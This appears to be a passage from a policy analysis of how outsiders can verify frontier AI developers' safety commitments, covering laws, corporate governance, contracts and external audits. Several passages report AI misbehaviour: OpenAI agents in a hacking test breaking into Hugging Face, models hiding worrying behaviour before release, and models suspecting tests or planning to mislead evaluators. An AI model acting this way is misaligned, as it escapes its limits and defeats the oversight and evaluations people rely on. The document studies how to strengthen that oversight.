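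Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment. Anthropic instead publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

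Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others continued without strong protections. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful research on the newest models. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments and the rest of the industry.

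These are serious reasons, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023. Rivals were always likely to continue, and a promise to stop was a valuable signal because stopping would be expensive. For more than two years, customers and recruits could treat the pledge as evidence that Anthropic was careful, but Anthropic then withdrew it without having to compensate anyone. Under the previous version, the company's board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, and no customer or regulator had a vote.

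Anthropic handled the change more openly than xAI or Google DeepMind had handled theirs. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it published extensive reasoning, so customers could see what they had lost and decide whether the explanation was convincing. Outsiders had to infer what happened to OpenAI's compute pledge from resignations and anonymous sources.

### When a promise depends on rivals

A promise that depends on what rivals do commits a developer to less than an unconditional one, but it may be more believable. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pause or continue. The table shows what each would gain or lose, in millions of dollars.

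| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gains 30, B gains 30 | A loses 40, B gains 50 |
| A continues | A gains 50, B loses 40 | both gain 0 |

If A promises to pause whatever happens, B gains 50 by continuing and only 30 by pausing, so B continues. A then loses 40 by keeping its word. B should expect A to break the promise unless A would lose more than 40 by doing so.

If A promises to pause only as long as B does, B gains 30 by pausing and nothing by continuing, so it has a reason to pause if it believes A. A could still gain an extra 20 by continuing in secret, but a penalty of just over 20 is enough to prevent that. The conditional promise needs only about half the penalty, and it also changes what B wants to do.

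A mutual commitment to pause training works only if each developer can see whether the other has paused. Training runs take place inside data centers that a rival cannot inspect, so both companies would need an outside check that they trust. Without one, either company might suspect that the other was continuing in secret and do the same.

Anthropic's new condition partly resembles this bargain. If its closest rivals stopped, Anthropic would gradually gain a significant lead and lose its excuse for continuing. But Anthropic alone decides whether its lead is significant and whether the danger is great enough, which makes the commitment easy to avoid.

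Google DeepMind's revised framework allows it to consider how much risk a release would add compared with what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry. If each developer accepts slightly more risk than the one before it, all of them may end up accepting far more than they did at first without breaking their own rules.

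Developers can also make conditional and unconditional promises at the same time. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a message that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He made no exception for a close race with a competitor. Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) but will not slow down unilaterally. Customers who want to know what Anthropic would do in a close race should probably give more weight to the written policy than to Amodei's message.

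### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it does not, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework is a binding commitment because the developer cannot waive this penalty.

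The penalty is small for the companies concerned. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Deterring the careless developer in the earlier example took a penalty of about $317 million. Several violations would cost more than one, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more through publicity and the release of internal documents than through the fine.

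SB 53 may do more to raise the chance that a broken commitment is exposed. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Engineers are much better placed than any customer to notice a breach, such as a monitoring system that has been switched off for months.

SB 53 holds a developer to its current framework, but the developer still writes that framework and can weaken it later. When a developer makes an important change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have exposed the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind, but it would not have prevented them.

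A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of its legal compliance document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. The pause pledge was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could drop it without breaking its compliance framework.

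Fines for breaking a framework also give lawyers a reason to make it vague. A company that promises to test every new model for twelve named dangers breaks that promise if it misses any one of them, so it faces much more legal risk than a company that promises only to consider appropriate testing. A law could prevent this by specifying what a framework must promise at minimum, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their approach to a list of topics.

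New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher figure gives a developer slightly more reason to correct a problem after its first fine, but it is still tiny next to the revenue of the largest companies. Developers cannot amend either law, but they can lobby state legislatures to do so or ask Congress to pass a federal law that overrides both.

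### Public benefit status

A company can also put a promise in its charter, the legal document that establishes it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

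Only shareholders, not people harmed by an AI accident, can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A small group of committed investors could afford this, but they would probably lose, because Delaware courts accept a balance struck by informed directors with no personal interest in the decision unless no reasonable person would approve it.

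Public benefit status therefore lets directors put safety first but does little to force them to. This permission gives them some legal protection. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term. An investor who later sued over a delayed model would have a weak case. But an ordinary company's directors can usually defend a safety delay too, by arguing that an accident would be bad for business.

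A careless developer could become a benefit corporation almost as easily as a careful one, and the status can be temporary. CNBC's *Elon Musk's xAI secretly dropped its benefit corporation status while fighting OpenAI* (2025) reported that xAI, founded as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it. In Delaware, the board can propose the same change and shareholders can approve it by a simple majority, unless the company's charter makes it harder.

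### Anthropic's Trust and founders' share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more unusual attempt to restrain a developer. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can appoint directors who will do so.

A developer that cared only about profit would be reluctant to give most of its board seats to people who gain nothing when its share price rises, while a careful developer would have less to fear from them. The Trust could therefore help outsiders tell the two kinds of developer apart, unless the founders can count on the trustees never to object.

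*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Their own strong reputations make them less likely to approve something reckless to please the company. Mowshowitz nevertheless sees the Trust as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Trustees who are not AI specialists may depend on the company's staff to tell them when something is wrong.

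The Trust has not always used all of its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published under a pseudonym, describes the board in early October 2026, shortly before the share sale. One of the four seats that the Trust fills was empty, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he would have had the deciding vote if the directors had split along these lines over a dangerous model.

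The seven co-founders have their own special share, called Class F. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

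The Class F share protects the founders from investors who want faster growth, but it does not constrain the founders. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. Even founders who sincerely care about safety may find it hard to judge a risky release objectively with this much money at stake. The Trust is the main check on them.

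The strength of that check depends on who can change the rules. According to loops, before the share sale Anthropic could convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The charter gave shareholders no other way to overrule the Trust. But the agreement that governs the Trust is not public, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

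Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust together. Employees vote on certain matters through another special class of shares, and he says these votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have given up much of their wealth may be more willing than ordinary shareholders to defend a costly safety decision. But if he is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only as long as enough employees side with the trustees.

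The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what will happen when the founders' share lapses. The board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms, so new owners will take longer to replace the directors. If someone not committed to Anthropic's mission obtained the Trust's share, the charter would still require directors to follow provisions on the company's public purpose, but those provisions would be much harder to enforce because the body meant to choose independent directors would be gone.

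Under the Trust arrangement, Anthropic loses no money if it breaks a promise, but its directors and managers risk losing their jobs. That may influence them more than a fine on the company would. For customers, the best evidence that the Trust works would be a public case in which it opposed the founders and won.

### Contract terms

A customer can write a safety promise into its contract with a developer. The developer then cannot change the promise without the customer's agreement, and the customer can go to court if the developer breaks it. Large business customers can negotiate such terms, but people who click "accept" on a chatbot's website usually agree that the company may change its terms after giving notice.

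Suppose 100 businesses each pay a developer $2 million a year, and their contracts require it to keep a team that monitors its models for dangerous behavior. The developer could save $50 million a year by closing the team. Business software contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees, which here would total $200 million. That would deter a breach if every customer found out and recovered the full amount. If only ten did, the developer would pay $20 million and be $30 million better off.

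Even those ten customers might recover very little. They would normally have to show that the breach caused them a loss, and a missing safety team causes no loss until something goes wrong. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish rather than compensate. The penalty of several hundred million dollars in the earlier example would be hard to justify as compensation to a customer who pays $2 million a year.

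The right to cancel a contract and recover prepaid fees is more practical, especially if an inspector's report is enough to trigger it, because the customer then does not have to prove harm. The developer has a reason to keep working on safety throughout the contract, since it could lose many customers at once after a bad inspection. This works best when customers can easily switch to another supplier.

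Contracts do little for people who are not parties to them. If a criminal uses a developer's model to attack a hospital, for example, the hospital usually cannot sue under the developer's contract with a bank.

A developer's contracts with its employees can make its other promises easier to check. In the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of the company, in ways that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on protecting employees who speak up. A developer that can silence former employees can keep a failure like the one over OpenAI's compute pledge hidden for much longer.

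### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

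The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for an auditor who could find out whether a company is keeping its word. Customers would benefit only if they could learn what the auditor found. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them and allow the public to verify it. The public cannot do so if only the company's board sees the audit.

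The Accord is much weaker than SB 53 on penalties. California's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its own framework, while a company that ignores the Accord breaks no law. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". A president can pressure companies in other ways, such as through government contracts, but he can also decide not to. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so a company that broke the Accord to release a model sooner might reasonably expect him to forgive it.

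## External audits and who pays the auditor

An external audit is an independent body's check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. The auditor can read records that customers will never see and tell them its conclusions, so a good audit could make hidden safety work much more visible. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the Accord did not say how these reviews should work. At present, developers choose their auditors, sometimes pay them, and control most of what they can look at.

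### From scope to publication

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) working inside the company, and hires an auditor to confirm this. The developer and auditor must first agree on the scope. If the audit covers only the model on sale, the auditor will not examine agents that only the developer's staff use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole organization, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

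A narrow scope can also leave out the cause of a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outside researchers investigated, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behavior arose in training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the developer against. A developer's claim to do "monitoring" could mean that an engineer reviews every alert within an hour, or that software saves logs that nobody reviews. If the standard is the developer's own safety framework, the developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice, and that they choose their own measures rather than rely on the company's preferred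 ones.

Once the audit begins, the developer decides what evidence to hand over. It might supply two weeks of monitoring records when the auditor asked for six months, or offer interviews only with its best-run team. It can also limit which versions of a model the auditor sees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that a model may show worrying behavior partway through training and then hide or lose it before release. An auditor who examined only the finished model would miss that behavior.

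In the example, the auditor could then plant a misbehaving agent to test whether the monitoring system catches it. This works only if the developer doesn't know which agent to look for. Evaluators have a similar problem when they send test questions to a model through the developer's servers, because the developer can read the questions and train its next model to answer them well.

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage leads, described a way to prevent this. According to MINT Research, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not read, while AVERI could not read the model's weights. Both sides approved the software in advance, and the test ran in a sealed, encrypted part of Google's cloud. The method was not completely secure against Google, because AVERI had to accept some code that it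 could not inspect and Google's own services helped verify that the machine was running the approved software.

Even well-protected tests have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure researchers can learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings. A monitoring system that catches a planted agent in a quiet week might miss a real one when thousands are working at once.

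After testing, the auditor drafts an opinion and usually shows it to the developer. This is useful because the developer can correct factual mistakes. But the developer can also push to change "serious weakness" to "area for improvement", and an auditor that hopes for another contract or continued access may agree. The nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

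The developer may also control what the public reads. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such terms are normal for protecting trade secrets, but in AI the same information may also be evidence of a safety problem. OpenAI's November 2026 pilots with outside assessors include a partial remedy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and that Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

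AVERI gave Google a confidential report after its test, and the public never saw a safety score for Gemini. The pilot therefore showed a good way to run an audit but gave customers no evidence about the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors send full reports to company boards, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a shorter version that states the scope, reasoning and conclusions. They also suggest that each conclusion lapse automatically when the conditions it depends on change.

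### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it can conclude | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | relies heavily on information from the company | mainly how a particular system behaves | starting point for all frontier AI |
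| AAL-2 | sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements | more about risks across the company | near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | firmer conclusions about the whole company | not yet feasible, needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | leaves the least to trust | that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | not yet feasible, needs research and pilots |

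The best audits in January 2026 reached only AAL-1. A clean AAL-1 result means roughly that, if the company's information was accurate and complete, the system behaved acceptably. It does little to expose a careless developer that is willing to lie, the kind customers most need to identify. An AAL-2 audit would make such a lie harder to sustain, because the auditor could compare what managers said with internal records and interviews.

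Even at a high assurance level, an auditor with excellent access could find a serious problem and understate it to protect the next contract. Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate requirement. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and people to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits.

### How much a pass should change a customer's mind

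The value of passing an audit depends mostly on how often careless developers fail. Suppose half of all developers are careful and 95 percent of careful developers pass. The other 5 percent of careful developers fail through bad luck or an auditor's mistake.

If a lax auditor reviews 100 careful and 100 careless developers, and passes 95 of the careful ones and 60 of the careless ones, then 95 of the 155 that pass are careful. A customer who sees a pass should therefore put the chance that the developer is careful at 61 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent the customer started with. If a stricter auditor passes the same 95 careful developers but only 20 careless ones, the chance rises to 95/115, or 83 percent.

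Passing more careful developers would barely make the certificate more informative. If the strict auditor passed all of them instead of 95 percent, the probability that a certified developer is careful would still be about 83 percent. An auditor that wants a more informative certificate should work on catching careless developers.

Suppose a developer may try three strict auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the best result. A careless developer has a 51 percent chance of failing all three audits (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it passes at least one 49 percent of the time. A careful developer almost always passes at least one. The probability that a developer with a pass is careful falls to about 67 percent, even though the auditors are just as strict as before.

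Customers would learn far more if the developer had to publish all three results. Three passes would raise the probability above 99 percent, while one pass and two failures would lower it to about 2 percent. A developer that is allowed to hide its failures can present either record as a single pass.

Real auditors may make the same mistakes, especially if a developer gives them all the same misleading records. A careless developer then gains less by shopping around, because if one auditor isn't fooled, the others probably won't be either. But three passes are also weaker evidence, since one deception could have produced them all.

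How the auditor charges also matters. As in the earlier examples, suppose a developer gains $100 million if customers believe it is careful. A careless developer has a 20 percent chance of passing a strict audit, so each attempt is worth $20 million to it on average. If every attempt costs $30 million in fees and preparation, whatever the result, the careless developer has no reason to try even once, while a careful developer gains about $65 million on average. If the developer pays the $30 million only when it passes, a careless developer gains $14 million on average from each attempt for as long as customers trust the certificate, and it can keep trying until an auditor passes it.

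### Why certifiers may reveal little

Even an honest certifier may not want to publish much. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that has no competitors and chooses its fee and how much to disclose. He found that it may do best by revealing almost nothing beyond whether a seller meets a minimal standard.

Suppose a developer's licence is worth between 0 and 100 to a customer, depending on the developer's quality, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own quality. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is 25. Only developers whose licences are worth more than 50 will pay it, because customers value an uncertified licence at 25, the average for the remaining developers. The certifier therefore earns 25 from half the developers, or an average of 12.5 per developer.

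The certifier can earn much more with a certificate that everyone passes. Customers learn nothing from such a certificate, so they value a certified developer at 50, the average for the whole market. If they also assume that any developer without the certificate is worth nothing, every developer will pay up to 50 for it. The certifier then takes everything the developers would otherwise have earned from customers' trust.

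Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Credit ratings are a less encouraging precedent. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that may understate risk to win business, issuers that buy only the most favorable ratings, and some investors who take ratings at face value. In this model, competition can make the market less efficient than a single agency would, because an issuer that dislikes one rating can go to another agency.

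In Lizzeri's model, buyers understand what a certificate means, and certifiers follow the disclosure rules they announce. In the ratings model, issuers see their rating before deciding whether to buy it, and some investors trust the rating without allowing for this. A large business customer might resemble Lizzeri's buyers, since it can ask a developer how many auditors it has hired and can read all their reports. A consumer who sees a badge on a chatbot's website is much more like the trusting investors.

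Bolton and his coauthors also conclude that agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and a failure that would damage an agency's reputation is less likely. AI auditors now work in a boom, and it could take many years for a rare catastrophe to reveal a bad audit. The model's remedy is to make issuers pay in advance and to publish every rating an agency produces, and the audit arithmetic supports both measures.

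### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India, many of which must have an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

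The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new audit system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team later repeated the measurements at some of the plants without the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the second team's.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Back-checks showed that the true figure was 59 percent. Many auditors had reported readings just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems, so it was not due only to hiring more honest people.

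Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old one, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The regulator could close plants that broke the rules badly, so their owners had good reason to clean up once they expected truthful reports.

If a similar improvement in AI auditing cut the lax auditor's false passes by 80 percent, from 60 in every 100 careless developers to 12, a customer who saw a pass would be 89 percent confident that the developer was careful, instead of 61 percent. But the experiment tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so its results don't show which of them a government with a small budget most needs.

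AI audits would also be harder to back-check than pollution audits. Two teams can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare the numbers. A second AI auditor could rerun some tests or read a random sample of the same records, but it would find it harder to check a judgment that managers take safety seriously. Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors, and few organizations can currently audit the most advanced models. Still, even random assignment from a list of five would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor.

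### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Unlike companies audited under the Gujarat system, Anthropic chose and pays the evaluator in its first arrangement for embedded evaluation. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it.

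Accenture was already an important business partner of Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic said at the time that the group would involve about 30,000 Accenture professionals. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

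Accenture would have a conflict of interest even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. Its consultants help other companies adopt AI, including Anthropic's, and a report that described Claude as unsafe could hurt that business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at the energy company Enron, where it earned millions from consulting while auditing the accounts.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, which are that developers should not own or govern evaluators, that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment or reward should depend on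 the findings. The letter had more than 200 signatures by October, when Reuters reported that it also called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

Accenture does not appear to meet the condition on other commercial business. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic pays more for favorable results, but a valuable partnership can have some of the same effect if Accenture fears that criticism would end it. Accenture's size may help a little, since a company with annual revenue of around $70 billion could survive losing one evaluation contract much more easily than a small nonprofit could.

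ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but wants governments or a pooled fund to pay evaluators in the long term. Anthropic says it is paying directly for now because the work is urgent and no settled funding system exists. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in more evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

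These answers deal with the fee but not with the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish. But for new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. That seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". If Faculty counts as a new firm, customers should want to know whether Anthropic has ever refused to approve one of Faculty's reports.

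Spending a billion dollars on outside evaluation is weak evidence of care, since a careless developer could spend as much on a friendly evaluator. Giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's would be much better evidence. A careless developer would have more to fear from experienced outsiders who could watch training and question its engineers, if they could publish what they found.

### Other ways to pay

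An auditor could refuse developers' money. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, although it accepts credits for using several developers' models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, also says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it is discussing a self-funded role in Anthropic's embedded evaluation. Yet AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Auditors can also be influenced by donors, former employers and friends, since the field is small and many of the experts know each other.

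Charitable money may be too scarce to pay for annual audits of a growing industry. Brundage has suggested either a fund that the whole industry pays into or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". If a regulator chose the auditor, for example, a developer would still cover the cost but could not switch auditors after a bad report. An insurer could also choose the auditor for a developer it covers. It would want accurate findings if it had to pay for accidents, though it would pay only up to the policy limit.

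*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding a shared association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV organizations that now inspect cars and many other products.

Shared funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors may still own shares in a developer, especially if they used to work there, or hope to work for one later. The people running an industry fund could also be reluctant to rehire auditors who embarrass its largest contributors. Gujarat's auditors didn't face that risk, because neither the plants nor their trade association chose them.

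### Three approaches to audit law

Illinois has gone furthest toward requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and according to MINT Research, its audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 offered developers a reward for passing an outside review, and AB 1405 dealt mainly with the auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813, as introduced | California AB 1405, in its 2025 text |
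|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | those with annual revenue above $500 million must commission an independent audit every year | may seek certification voluntarily | no general duty to have an audit |
| Auditors | must be independent third parties | private bodies that the attorney general has approved | must enroll with the state before carrying out covered audits |
| Main benefit to outsiders | developers publish a summary of the audit | the state can withdraw its approval from a poor certifier | a public list of auditors and a way to report misconduct |
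| Main incentive | legal duty | a defense against some lawsuits | complaints and loss of reputation |

SB 315 requires large developers to be audited, so a careful developer no longer has to worry that it alone will pay for an audit, and customers don't have to guess why a large developer has not had one. But the developer still hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. It also publishes only a high-level summary, which could leave out the evidence customers need to tell whether it passed narrowly or comfortably.

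These are compliance audits, so they are only as strict as the rules they check. If a law mainly requires a developer to follow its own framework, as SB 53 does, a developer that promised very little could still receive an excellent report.

Customers usually cannot judge an auditor's work any better than they can judge a developer's, so audits are themselves a credence good. The public list in AB 1405 would help customers find out who an auditor is, and complaints could reveal a pattern of bad work, but enrollment alone would not show that an auditor was competent. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board the United States created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies after the Enron scandal. Such a body could do the back-checks that seem to have helped in Gujarat.

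Under the original version of SB 813, a developer could defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that an approved body had certified its model. This defense created the strongest reason to seek a certificate, but it could also attract the developers that expect the most accidents, because they would benefit most from the protection.

Suppose lawsuits would cost a careless developer $80 million on average and a careful one $8 million, and that a certificate would defeat all of them. Including the $100 million from customers' trust, the certificate is then worth $180 million to the careless developer and $108 million to the careful one. If the careless developer has a 20 percent chance of passing, an attempt is now worth $36 million to it on average, more than the $30 million cost that previously deterred it. To deter careless developers again, the certifier would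 have to pass fewer than about 17 percent of them.

The attorney general could withdraw approval from certifiers that were too lenient, but only after discovering the problem. Until then, if there were several approved certifiers, developers could choose the most lenient one, much as bond issuers did with rating agencies. If the state assigned the certifier and published every failed attempt, developers would gain much less from shopping around.

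## Outside testing before release and evaluators inside the company

An auditor can judge only what a developer lets it see. Until recently, most outside testers could do little more than send prompts to a model shortly before its release and study the replies. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators and giving them access to some internal systems. These evaluators can learn far more about hidden safety work than earlier testers could, but customers benefit only from what the evaluators are free to publish.

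### What different kinds of access reveal

Suppose a tester with "black-box" access, who can only type requests and read the replies, wants to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a bank's network. If the model produces a working attack, it clearly could. If it refuses, the tester doesn't know whether the model lacks the skill, a safety filter blocked the reply, or a cleverer request would have worked.

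A developer can remove some of this doubt by letting testers switch off the filters. Google did so for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and gave outside groups several weeks with one version of the model, according to a passage from its technical report quoted under the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Testers who can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) may uncover skills that its refusals hide. The raw chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, may show that the model suspected a test or planned to mislead the tester.

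Other questions require evidence from earlier in the model's development. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator can compare them to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared and whether later training removed it or only made it harder to notice. Training data and records of what the developer rewarded may show where the behavior came from. Employees can point an evaluator to evidence it would not have thought to request, such as a test that the company stopped running after a bad result.

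A taxonomy from January 2026 sorts outside evaluations into three access levels, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for audits. At level 1, evaluators can only query the model, and the developer tells them very little about it. At level 2, they see part of the model's inner workings and receive substantial information about it. At level 3, they have full access to the model, including its weights, and receive comprehensive information. Level 3 probably allows the most accurate assessments and might suit a model that is a major advance over earlier ones, but it also gives outsiders the most material that they could leak.

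Even excellent access is of limited use to an evaluator with too little time. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they began with two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

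### From informal tests to critical reviews

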